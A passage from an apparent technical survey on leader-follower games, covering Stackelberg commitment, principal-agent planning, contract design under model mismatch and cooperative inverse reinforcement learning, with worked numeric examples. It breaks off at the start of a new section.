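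When both parties are learning algorithms, the order of training matters. Garrido-Merchán explains that the leader's updates should account for how the follower will adapt, for example by training the follower fully after each change to the leader. If both update at the same rate and ignore each other's adaptation, they are playing the simultaneous game.

The leader no longer has to guess what the follower believes about its policy, because it has announced that policy. A constraint that the follower must choose a best response to the policy replaces that part of the chain of beliefs the two hold about each other. But the leader may still not know what the follower wants or has seen.

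### When the leader doesn't know the follower's type

Garrido-Merchán analyzes the same matrix, except that the follower earns 1 instead of 2 when the leader plays B and the follower plays D. The follower then chooses D only if $p \le 1/2$, and the leader can earn at most 3.5.

Suppose the leader doesn't know which of these two followers it faces. If it commits to $p = 2/3$ and meets the second one, the follower plays C and the leader earns only 5/3, less than the 2 it would get without committing. If it commits to $p = 1/2$, it earns 3.5 from either follower. Committing to $p = 2/3$ is better only if the leader is at least 92% sure that it faces the first follower.

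This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which each possible follower is a type in Harsanyi's sense. Finding the best commitment becomes NP-hard because the leader must consider combinations of responses from different types. Jain and colleagues describe a system that scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. The leader had 784 actions and faced up to four types of attacker with eight actions each, so there were up to 4,096 combinations of responses. Their solver took about 80 seconds.

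A leader that doesn't know the types' payoffs could try to learn them over repeated rounds. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) shows that seeing the follower's actions may not be enough, because the profitable commitments can lie in a tiny region and the follower's actions may give no useful clue until the leader happens to try one of them. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the leader's total loss compared with the best commitment can be on the order of $2^{64}$, even with few actions and types. If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, the paper's algorithm has a total loss that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

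The follower may lack information too, because it can know the leader's probabilities without knowing how the leader's coin landed. Letchford and colleagues give an example in which it is critical when the follower learns the result. The follower can leave immediately, which gives it 2 and the leader nothing. If it stays, it can take a safe option, which gives it 1 and the leader 2, or gamble on the coin, which gives it 3 or 0 and the leader nothing.

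If the follower never learns the result of the coin flip, staying is worth at most 1.5, so it leaves. If it learns the result before deciding whether to stay, it stays only when the gamble will pay. The leader gets nothing in either case. But if the leader promises to reveal the result after the follower has decided to stay and before it picks an option, staying is worth 2 on average. A slight bias in the coin is then enough to persuade the follower to stay, and the leader earns almost 1.

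### Why can't the leader plan backwards?

A single agent in an MDP can plan backward, working out its best last action first, then the best action before that, and so on. In *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, Cruz (1975) explains that the follower can also plan this way as long as the leader keeps to its policy, but the leader generally cannot.

The following game adapts an example that Conitzer suggested to Vorobeychik and Singh, with a small cost added for carrying out the threat:

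1. The follower either takes something from the leader, which earns the follower 1 and costs the leader 10, or leaves it alone, which changes nothing.
2. The leader sees what the follower did. It then either punishes the follower, which costs the follower 10 and the leader 1, or does nothing.

The leader has four deterministic policies to choose from.

| Leader's policy | Follower's total if it takes | Follower's total if it doesn't | Follower's choice | Leader's total |
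|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | 1 | 0 | Take | −10 |
| Always punish | −9 | −10 | Take | −11 |
| Punish only if the follower doesn't take | 1 | −10 | Take | −10 |
| Punish only if the follower takes | −9 | 0 | Don't take | 0 |

If the leader plans backwards, it starts with the second step, where it loses 1 by punishing and 0 by doing nothing. It therefore does nothing, whatever happened before. The follower foresees this and takes, and the leader loses 10. If the leader instead commits to punishing the follower only if it takes, the follower does not take, so the leader never has to punish and loses nothing.

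Backward planning fails because the benefit of the threat comes at the first step, before the leader would have to carry it out. If the follower took anyway, perhaps by mistake, a leader that could reconsider would drop the threat. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

Promises have the same problem. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot or let it continue. Under backward planning, the first player, the leader, ends the game immediately and earns 1, while the follower earns 0. If the leader can commit to letting the game continue, they can reach an outcome where the leader earns 2 and the follower earns 4.

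Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, had already illustrated the properties of such policies with a two-stage game. Cruz also defines a safer solution, in which the leader considers only policies that it would still want to follow at every later step. He suggests it for governments setting economic policies that private firms respond to. This solution removes the temptation to change course, but it also rules out useful threats. In the example with punishment, it leaves the leader with −10.

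The threat also requires the leader to react to what the follower did. In Conitzer's original version, the second state is the same whatever the follower does, so a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, can't treat a follower that took differently from one that didn't. Increasing the initial harm can make the leader's loss from such a policy arbitrarily large. Vorobeychik and Singh had published a proof that memoryless policies were always enough, and this example led them to correct it. Memoryless policies are enough when the leader and follower share a reward, because the two can then solve one MDP together.

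### Planning with credible sets

Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, made backward planning work for the leader by redefining the state. A team's planner can track a single occupancy state because it chooses everyone's rules, but a leader chooses only its own, and the follower's best response depends on the leader's whole policy, including rules it hasn't chosen yet. The leader's planner therefore keeps every occupancy state that the follower's behaviour could have produced, a collection called a credible set.

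In the game with the threat, the credible set after the first step has two members. In one, the follower took, so the leader has −10 and the follower has 1. In the other, both have 0. Each rule for the second step updates both members and produces one row of the table.

Only at the end, when the leader's policy is complete, does the planner work out what the follower would have done. It picks the member with the highest total for the follower and breaks ties in the leader's favour. If $\rho_L(o)$ and $\rho_F(o)$ are the two players' total rewards in member $o$, the value of a final credible set $c$ is

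$$V(c) = \max\Big\{\rho_L(o) \,:\, o \in \arg\max_{o' \in c} \rho_F(o')\Big\}.$$

At earlier steps, the leader chooses the rule $\delta_L$ that leads to the best next credible set:

$$V_t(c) = \max_{\delta_L} V_{t+1}\big(\mathcal{T}(c, \delta_L)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ applies the leader's rule together with every possible rule for the follower. This is a Bellman equation again. It gives the right answer because each credible set still contains the choices the follower might have made earlier, so the planner can see how a later threat would affect them. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the conversion preserves the leader's optimal value.

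As with occupancy states, the problem is still hard after the conversion. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a deterministic, memoryless leader policy can earn a given reward, whereas the same question for a single agent in an MDP is in P. Letchford and colleagues had shown that the problem is NP-hard however much memory the leader has, although they could compute approximate solutions if the leader had unlimited memory and could send signals. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2023) point out that the problem is also NP-hard in games with private observations, even if a mediator can recommend a complete plan to each player in advance.

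Dibangoye and colleagues' algorithm works with a sample of credible sets. Its error is bounded, and the bound shrinks as the sample covers the possibilities more closely. The table shows the leader's total reward in five small games.

| Game | Horizon | Credible sets, leader with memory | Credible sets, memoryless leader | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Centipede | 6 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 |
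| Match | 3 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Match | 6 | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Tiger | 6 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Shared channel | 6 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Patrolling | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Credible sets helped in two of the five games, and memory helped only in Match, a game from Vorobeychik and Singh. In the other three games, the players' interests either coincide or are directly opposed, so ordinary backward planning already finds the right value, and does so much faster. In the shared-channel game, it took 0.09 seconds, compared with 209 for credible sets with memory. Two older methods, which consider the follower's complete policies, exceeded the ten-minute limit in every game at a horizon of three.

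The tiger game here is much easier than the usual one because both players can see the state and open the prize door together for 20 points at every step. Dibangoye and colleagues leave games with hidden states to future work.

### Will the follower see and believe the commitment?

In the first matrix, if the follower plays D, the leader has a reason to break its commitment and play A every time, because A earns it 4 and B earns it 3. If the follower suspects this, it plays C and the leader gets 2 again. As Garrido-Merchán notes, a party is a leader only if the follower can observe its policy.

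The leader, the party that commits first, can make its policy hard to change. For machine-learning systems, Garrido-Merchán gives the example of freezing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The leader can also let the follower watch what it does. Security researchers often assume that attackers study patrols before they act, and so learn how likely each patrol is.

A follower who watches the leader's moves can detect a large departure from the promised policy much sooner than a small one. If the leader promises to play A two-thirds of the time but always plays it, the follower will have seen ten A's in a row after ten rounds, which an honest leader would produce less than 2% of the time. If the leader instead plays A 70% of the time, the follower should switch to C, but it would need about 800 rounds before the difference between 67% and 70% was twice the standard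 error.

### What if the follower doesn't respond as expected?

When $p = 2/3$, the follower is indifferent, so it may not choose D even if it believes the leader. If it chooses C, the leader gets 5/3 instead of 11/3. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 there is a single optimal commitment, and it is either deterministic and stable or mixed and unstable.

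A mixed optimum is almost always unstable because the follower almost always has more than one best response to it. If the follower strictly preferred one response, the leader could increase its payoff by slightly raising the probability of whichever of its actions had the higher payoff, without changing that response. The only exception is when the actions it mixes have exactly the same payoff, which almost never happens with random payoffs.

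The possible loss is usually not negligible either. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the loss is $\Delta$ or less is at most roughly proportional to $\Delta/W$. But real games are not random, and when the players' interests are directly opposed, every such equilibrium is stable.

The leader can usually avoid the tie by giving up only a little payoff, so the tie is not a strong argument against mixed commitments. The table shows what happens in the first matrix as the leader lowers $p$.

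| Probability of A | Follower's loss from choosing C | Leader's payoff if the follower plays D | Leader's payoff if it plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0 | 3.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 3.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

At 0.65, a follower that chooses its best response will play D without any convention about ties, and the leader gives up less than 0.02. Von Stengel and Zamir show that a leader can get this close to the optimum in almost all games. Bulinski and colleagues warn that in some security games, limits on how the defender can use its resources may prevent such a small adjustment. They also warn that a commitment close to the tie is still risky if the follower sometimes accepts a slightly worse option, because it then loses very little by choosing C.

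Robust models deal with this by assuming that the follower may choose any action within some margin $\delta$ of its best one, and will pick the one worst for the leader. The leader in this game should then set $p$ just below $(2-\delta)/3$. With a margin of 0.5, it earns almost 3.5 as long as the follower stays within that margin. Bulinski and colleagues caution that such methods don't scale to large games.

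In models of bounded rationality, the follower is instead less likely to make a mistake when it would lose more payoff by doing so. Suppose $\lambda = 5$ and the follower chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, as in the model that Qu and colleagues fitted to people's choices. At $p = 2/3$, the follower picks C half the time, and the leader earns 2.67 on average, less than the 3.00 it would earn by always playing B. The leader's best commitment is now to play A about 44% of the time, which earns about 3.38.

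## How does a principal plan for an agent with its own interests and private information?

A leader that commits to a policy often has to leave some decisions to the follower. For example, an employer can set pay in advance but can't control how hard an employee will work. Economists study how a principal in this position should plan for an agent with its own rewards.

The agent may take actions the principal can't see, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard. It may also know something the principal doesn't, which they call hidden information or adverse selection. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal Agent Problems* treats both as special cases of one problem. In pure moral hazard the agent has no private information, and in pure adverse selection it decides only whether to take part.

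A principal has to give its agent both a prescription and a reason to follow it, whereas a team's coordinator can rely on members to follow their prescriptions because they all share a reward.

### Reports, recommendations and actions

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, combine both difficulties in one model. The principal and the agent act in a POMDP with a finite horizon, and each has its own observations, actions and rewards. Every step has four stages:

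1. The principal and the agent each receive a private observation.
2. The agent reports its observation, truthfully or not. The principal then recommends an action to the agent.
3. Both act at the same time, and the agent may ignore the recommendation.
4. Each receives its own reward, and the world moves to a new state.

Before the first step, the principal commits to a policy that specifies its recommendations and its own actions for every possible history. The agent knows this policy and responds to maximize its own total reward.

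If only the principal observes and only the agent acts, the model describes persuasion, or information design. Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.3, and only the principal can see whether it is. The principal always wants the agent to replace the machine. The agent wants to replace it only if it is faulty, and loses as much by replacing a working machine as by keeping a faulty one. If the principal reveals nothing, the agent never replaces the machine. If the principal always reveals the truth, the agent replaces it 30% of the time.

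The principal can do better by recommending a replacement whenever the machine is faulty and also in 3/7 of the cases where it isn't. There is then a 30% chance that the machine is faulty and the principal recommends replacing it, and a 30% chance that it works and the principal still recommends replacing it. A recommendation to replace is therefore right half the time, which is just enough for the agent to follow it, so the agent replaces the machine 60% of the time. The numbers come from a courtroom example that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow used when they introduced this kind of persuasion in 2011.

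If only the agent observes and only the principal acts, the model describes mechanism design. Suppose a branch office has a fault each day that is equally likely to be serious or trivial, and only the branch manager can see which. Head office decides whether to send a repair crew. Sending one gains head office 2 if the fault is serious and loses it 2 if the fault is trivial. The manager gains 4 from a crew if the fault is serious and 1 if it is trivial, and so always wants one. On a single day, the manager would report whatever brings the crew, so the report is worthless and head office earns 0 on average whatever it does.

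Over two days head office can do better, provided it learns the truth at the end of each day. On the first day it sends a crew only if the manager reports a serious fault. On the second day it sends a crew whatever the manager reports, unless the first day's report was false. By reporting a trivial fault as serious, the manager would gain 1 on the first day but lose 2.5 on average on the second. So the manager tells the truth on the first day, and head office earns 1 on average.

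### When can the principal assume honesty?

A policy is incentive compatible if the agent can do no better than to report truthfully and follow every recommendation. Let $V_A(\pi,\rho)$ be the agent's expected total reward when the principal commits to $\pi$ and the agent follows a plan $\rho$ for what to report and do. If $\bot$ is the honest and obedient plan, the condition is

$$V_A(\pi,\bot) \ge V_A(\pi,\rho) \quad \text{for every plan } \rho.$$

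The principal usually loses nothing by considering only such policies. Suppose the manager's best response to some other policy is to report every fault as one grade worse than it is. Head office can announce that it will add the extra grade itself. The manager then gets the same result by telling the truth and has no reason to exaggerate. Economists call this argument the revelation principle. It also applies to recommendations, since the principal can recommend whatever the agent would have done instead of following the original recommendation.

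The argument depends on the principal's commitment. Without it, the principal is free to use what it learns, so an agent may deliberately produce less in the first period to avoid a more demanding schedule in the next. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, which economists call the ratchet effect.

### Planning with pairs of rewards

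Like other leaders, the principal generally can't plan backwards using only one number for each state. Gan and colleagues instead calculate an inducible value set. This set contains every pair of expected future rewards, one for the principal and one for the agent, that some policy can produce when the agent responds as well as it can.

This two-step game adapts part of an example from their appendix. In the first step, the agent either works or rests. Working lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3 and raises the principal's by 2, while resting changes neither payoff. Both the principal and the agent then know which the agent chose. In the second step, only the principal sees the result of a coin flip, and the agent calls heads or tails. A correct call adds 1 to the agent's payoff, and a wrong call adds 1 to the principal's.

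We work out the last step first. If the principal says nothing about the coin, the agent guesses and both expect a payoff of 0.5. If the principal always names the correct side, the agent gets 1 and the principal gets 0. By naming the correct side with a probability $x$ between 0.5 and 1, the principal can achieve any pair of expected payoffs $(1-x,\,x)$, with its own payoff first. It can't push the agent's below 0.5, because the agent can ignore the advice and guess.

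The principal can therefore reward the agent's work with accurate advice.

| Principal's policy for the second step | Agent's total if it works | Agent's total if it rests | Agent's choice | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.2 | 0.5 | Rest | 0.5 |
| 80% accurate advice in any case | 0.5 | 0.8 | Rest | 0.2 |
| 80% accurate advice only after work | 0.5 | 0.5 | Work | 2.2 |
| Perfect advice only after work | 0.7 | 0.5 | Work | 2.0 |

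The third policy is best if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. The pairs for the whole game form a quadrilateral with corners at (2.2, 0.5), (2.0, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The principal picks the corner with the highest first number, (2.2, 0.5).

A policy that doesn't depend on the first step must give the same advice whether the agent worked or rested. The agent therefore always rests, and the principal earns at most 0.5. A principal that can't commit also earns at most 0.5, because it has no reason to give any advice once the agent has worked.

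In general, let $o$ be the previous state and the actions that both parties took in it. A pair $v$ belongs to the set $\mathcal{V}_h(o)$ for step $h$ if the principal can find a rule for this step and a continuation pair $v'$ for each way the step could go, such that

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_h(s,\mathbf{a}) + v'\,\big], \qquad v' \in \mathcal{V}_{h+1}(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

and the agent can't gain by misreporting or disobeying in this step. Here $r_h$ is the pair of immediate rewards. The condition $v' \in \mathcal{V}_{h+1}$ prevents the principal from promising a future that it can't deliver.

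The sets depend only on the last state and actions, because earlier events don't affect what is still possible. With five states and nine joint actions, the planner needs 45 sets for each step, while there are about $3 \times 10^{16}$ sequences of ten state and joint-action pairs. In the coin game, the set for the second step is the same after work and after rest. The policy still depends on the past because it uses a different point from that set in each case.

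Each set is convex, because the principal can randomise between two policies and tell the agent which one it drew. The algorithm approximates the set by a polygon. It finds the agent's lowest and highest reward at each of several evenly spaced values of the principal's reward, then forms the polygon from these points and the points where the agent's reward is lowest and highest overall.

This introduces a small error in the principal's reward but none in the agent's. Even a small error in the agent's reward can matter, because an agent promised 0.79 instead of 0.8 for working would rest, and the principal's total would fall from 2.2 to 0.5. If the slices are $\epsilon/H$ apart, where $H$ is the number of steps, the final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the model, $H$ and $1/\epsilon$.

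Writing out the whole policy would still take exponential space. Instead, the principal keeps a target pair, updates it after each step, and computes its next move as it goes. In the coin game, the target starts at (2.2, 0.5) and becomes (0.2, 0.8) if the agent works or (0.5, 0.5) if it rests.

### Why must both parties learn what happened?

The efficient algorithm assumes that, after each step, both parties learn the state, the observations and the actions. Gan and colleagues call this hindsight observability. Each party's information stays private for only one step, as it does for teammates who share their observations with a delay. Both start the next step with the same information, so the principal doesn't have to track a growing set of beliefs that the agent might hold.

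Without this assumption, the problem is PSPACE-hard even if the principal sees everything. One example is a persuasion problem in which the agent sees nothing and the two parties' interests are exactly opposed. The principal gains nothing by sending signals, because the agent would ignore any signal that hurt it. The agent therefore faces an ordinary POMDP, and the principal has to solve it to calculate the agent's best total and, from that, its own.

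The principal cannot always act well without calculating, even though the optimal policy in this case is to stay silent. In a further example, the agent first chooses between a hard POMDP, from which the principal earns nothing, and the coin game. To attract the agent to the coin game while giving up as little as possible, the principal has to offer advice worth exactly as much to the agent as the POMDP, so it has to know the POMDP's value.

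### What if nobody knows the transition probabilities?

Gan and colleagues also consider $T$ repetitions of the whole problem, called episodes, in which neither party knows the transition probabilities at first. The principal spends the early episodes exploring, then uses one policy for the rest. Estimating the model accurately enough to keep the loss per episode near $\delta$ takes about $\zeta/\delta^2$ episodes, where $\zeta$ depends on the size of the problem. The total loss, or regret, is therefore roughly

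$$\frac{\zeta}{\delta^2} + T\delta.$$

Choosing $\delta = (\zeta/T)^{1/3}$ balances the two terms and gives regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Running 1,000 times as many episodes multiplies total regret by 100, so the average regret per episode falls by a factor of ten. The bound applies to both parties. Earlier work on sequential persuasion showed that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in general.

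The bound has an encouraging rate but large constants. For five states, nine joint actions, four joint observations and three steps, $\zeta$ is about 71 million, and the bound guarantees little until $T$ is larger than that. The method also relies on the agent being honest while the principal is still learning, because it makes lying unprofitable only in the limit. However, an agent that doesn't know the probabilities either would find it hard to work out a profitable lie.

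An agent has more to gain from misleading the principal if the principal is trying to learn what the agent wants. Suppose a seller faces the same buyer twice, and the buyer values the item at 3 or at 1 with equal probability. A fixed price of 3 earns the seller 3 on average over the two rounds. If the seller starts at 3 and cuts the price to 1 after a refusal, a buyer with the higher value will refuse the first time, and the seller earns only 1. More generally, against a patient, strategic buyer with a fixed private value, the seller can't earn more by changing the price than by keeping the best fixed price, a result Albert and colleagues call the No Learning Theorem.

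They also show that pricing is unusual in this respect. In randomly generated leader-follower games, the probability that the leader can profit from what it learns approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic.

### Paying for results

A principal can also influence its agent with money. A contract specifies a payment $b(o)$ for each outcome $o$ that the principal can observe. As *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains, the payments depend on outcomes because the principal can't see the agent's actions. Most computer scientists assume limited liability, which means the principal can't charge the agent.

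Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use an example in which effort costs the agent 0.8 and produces a good result with probability 0.9. Without effort, the probability is 0.1. A good result is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. If the principal pays $b$ for a good result, the agent makes an effort as long as

$$0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b,$$

which requires a payment of at least 1. The principal then earns $0.9 \times (1.56 - 1) = 0.5$ on average and the agent earns 0.1. If the principal could see the effort, it could pay exactly 0.8 for it and keep 0.6. The agent earns the extra 0.1 because it could always save itself the effort and hope for a lucky result.

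When the agent has more actions to choose from, the principal can use linear programming to find, for each action, the cheapest contract that makes that action the agent's best choice. The principal can then pick the action that gives it the highest payoff after paying the agent.

Now suppose the agent does two such jobs in a row. If the principal chooses the best contract for each job when it comes to it, it pays 1 for each good result and earns 1 in total. It can do slightly better by threatening to pay nothing for the second job if the first goes badly. The agent then has a future 0.1 to lose, so a payment of 0.9 for the first job is enough. The principal's total rises to about 1.06. (Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04, which leaves out the lucky results that an unpaid agent sometimes produces.)

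But a hard-working agent still fails at the first job 10% of the time. The principal then has to carry out the threat, which leaves both worse off. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's policy is best for it from every state onwards. Like the safer solution that Cruz proposed, this rules out threats that the principal would later want to drop. They argue that this equilibrium also suits learning algorithms better, since an agent that makes a mistake or tries something new doesn't set off a punishment that harms both parties.

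### Solving the two problems in turn

The agent faces an ordinary MDP when the principal's contracts are fixed, and the principal faces one when the agent's responses to every possible contract are fixed. Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm solves these two MDPs alternately until the contracts stop changing.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that the method reaches the equilibrium within $T+1$ rounds, where $T$ is now the number of steps. The last step has no future to consider, so the first round finds the right contracts there. The second round finds them for the step before, and so on. Within each step, one party always moves before the other, so the method avoids the poor equilibria where a team can get stuck when its members improve their policies in turn. With an infinite horizon, the method may never converge.

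They also tested a version in which both parties learn from experience. After training, they replaced the agent with one that always chose its best response. In randomly generated decision trees, the principal earned a reward within 1–2% of the optimum, even though it aimed for the right action in only about 90% of the states. Most of the mistakes were probably in states that rarely came up or made little difference.

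A larger test used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The pair therefore does best if each leaves the other's coins alone, but agents that learn selfishly don't do this. The principal could see the agents' actions and aimed to maximise their combined reward while paying as little as possible.

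The principal paid out just over 30% of the combined reward and matched the result of fully cooperative agents. New agents, trained from scratch under the same contracts, did almost as well and followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of states. Paying a fixed proportion of the reward, with the same total budget, worked much less well because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the principal had to add small extra payments to keep the agents from deviating.

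Later work has extended these methods. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains a principal to offer several different agents a share of the reward, with fairness between them as an aim. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) covers one-off contracts that have no exact solution. Learning contracts from outcomes alone is still hard when the agents' types are unknown. According to *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026), the best general guarantees allow regret to grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds or exponentially with the size of the problem.

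### Promises and progress reports

*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who can commit to threats. The principal does better when the contract can depend on the whole history, and planning is also easier. A nearly optimal policy can then be computed in polynomial time, whereas finding a nearly optimal contract among those that depend only on the current step and state is NP-hard.

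The method replaces the history with a promise, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it follows the recommendations. In the example with two jobs, the promise starts at 0.1, stays there after a good result, and drops to 0 after a bad one. The principal needs to know only the current step, the state and the promise. The agent's past actions can remain hidden because both parties see the state and, given the state, those actions don't affect what can happen next.

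The algorithm rounds the promises, so the agent may gain a tiny amount $\epsilon$ by disobeying. To correct this, the principal scales down its payments slightly and gives the agent a share $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the principal's reward. The agent then has little reason to choose anything that would hurt the principal much. Over ten steps with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the share is 1%, and the correction lowers the principal's total reward by at most 0.11 out of a possible 10.

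The principal can also use information that arrives partway through a job. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who earns 5 if a student's program works. Preparing costs the student 1.8 and leads to a good mid-term presentation 90% of the time. Without preparation, the presentation is always bad. After a good presentation the program is certain to work, and after a bad one it works 10% of the time with no further effort.

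If the teacher pays only for a working program, she has to offer about 2.22 and keeps 2.53 on average. If she instead pays 2 for a good presentation and nothing for the program, she keeps 2.75, because the presentation is better evidence of preparation and she no longer pays for programs that work by luck. Zhang and Fang show that payments midway through the job help only if the news at that point reveals something about the agent's earlier action. The option to end the job early can also help when the news shows only that the job is going badly.

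### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

All these contracts assume that both parties agree on how likely each outcome is. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, drop this assumption. Their principal knows the true transition probabilities $\mu^P$, while the agent plans with its own model $\mu^A$. To get the agent to choose action $a$ in state $s$, the principal looks for the payments that minimise its true expected cost,

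$$\min_{b \ge 0} \sum_{s'} \mu^P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s,s'),$$

subject to the condition that $a$ is the agent's best choice according to $\mu^A$. The agent's beliefs therefore determine which contracts work, and the true probabilities determine what they cost.

The single job with an effort cost of 0.8 shows the effect. Suppose the agent correctly believes it will succeed 10% of the time without effort, but may be wrong about how often it succeeds with effort, which is still 90%.

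| Agent's belief about effort | Payment for a good result | Principal earns | Agent expects to earn | Agent really earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 70% of the time | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Succeeds 90% of the time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always succeeds | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The principal has to pay a pessimistic agent more. If it ignored this pessimism and offered the usual payment of 1, the agent would make no effort, and the principal would earn only about 0.06.

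A principal can also exploit the agent's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that effort leads to a glowing review 20% of the time, when the true figure is 2%, and that it never gets one without effort. If the principal offers a bonus of 4 for a glowing review and no other payment, the agent expects the bonus to exactly cover its cost of effort. On average, the principal actually pays 0.08 and earns 1.32, while the agent loses 0.72. The agent accepts because the usual condition for taking part is that it expects not to lose, and this expectation also depends on its own beliefs.

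Yılmaz and colleagues found something similar when they compared shared and mismatched models in 20 small random problems, with payments capped at 2. When the models differed, the principal promised more but paid less, because the outcomes with large payments happened less often than the agent expected. The principal earned more than it did with a well-informed agent, and the agent earned less than it expected.

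The principal can do this only if it knows what the agent believes. In a second set of experiments, it began with 300 possible models of the agent and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule over 200 episodes. The state transitions followed the true probabilities, so they gave no evidence about the agent's beliefs. The principal had to learn from the agent's choices, which it could see in these experiments, by comparing them with what an agent with each model would have done. An I-POMDP agent that is unsure of another agent's transition function does much the same.

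With three steps per episode, the principal reliably identified the agent's model. With one step, it sometimes failed to, because the agent rarely or never visited some states and several models predicted the same choices in the others. When the researchers left the agent's model out of the set of 300, the estimates didn't settle on a single model, but the principal lost less when the set included more models close to the agent's. Small errors in the estimated probabilities sometimes led to large losses. Yılmaz and colleagues have not yet proved any guarantees for the method.

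The agent in these experiments never revises its model. A real agent would probably notice eventually that the glowing reviews weren't coming, and might stop trusting both its own estimates and the principal's offers. The principal would then have to consider how each contract affects the agent's beliefs as well as its actions.

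## What changes when the human knows the goal and the machine must find it out?

A principal has to use payments, threats or advice to get the right action from an agent with different interests. Much of this becomes unnecessary if the agent is a machine that has exactly the same goal as the human. But the machine can still do the wrong thing, because it may not know what that goal is.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a machine, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The original name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a program watches someone act, assumes the person is acting optimally, and works out which reward would explain the behaviour.

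Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using that method alone. First, a machine that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to get coffee for the person. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the machine poorly. To teach it well, they would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

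### The rules of the game

An assistance game is a tuple

$$\langle S, \{A_H, A_R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

where $A_H$ and $A_R$ are the actions of the human and the machine, and $\Theta$ is the set of goals the human might have. The reward $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$ depends on the true goal $\theta$, and both players receive it. At the start, chance draws a state and a goal from the prior $P_0$, which both players know. Only the human sees the goal, which never changes. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The machine's policy can use these states and actions, but not the rewards.

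The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning. The human teaches when a better-informed machine will earn them both more reward, and the machine learns for the same reason. There is only one human, so there is no need to decide whose goal counts, as there would be if several people instructed one machine.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with principal-agent models in economics, where the agents are people with desires of their own. They argue that a machine has whatever goal its programmers give it, so misalignment comes entirely from missing information. If the programmers could write down the right reward function, they could install it. Their model assumes that a machine has the goal it was given, which excludes a machine that acquired some other goal in training. Telling such a machine more about what the human wants would not make it helpful.

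### Why the machine's belief is enough

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, because two agents share a reward and one of them knows something the other does not. Solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete in general, but assistance games have a helpful structure. The only private information is the goal, so the amount of private information does not grow over time. In the two-agent tiger problem, by contrast, each agent hears another private growl at every step.

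Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the coordinator construction of Nayyar and colleagues. The coordinator sees the states and actions, but not the goal. It gives the human a rule that maps each possible goal to an action. The machine has no private information, so the coordinator gives it an action directly. The hidden state of the coordinator's POMDP is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, however long the game lasts. With 100 world states and five goals, there are 500 hidden states.

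Both players can see $s$, so the coordinator is unsure only about $\theta$. It has the same evidence as the machine, so it has the same belief. Some optimal joint policy therefore depends only on the current state, the machine's belief about the goal and, for the human, the goal itself. The human can calculate the machine's belief because she has seen everything the machine has seen.

### Paperclips and staples

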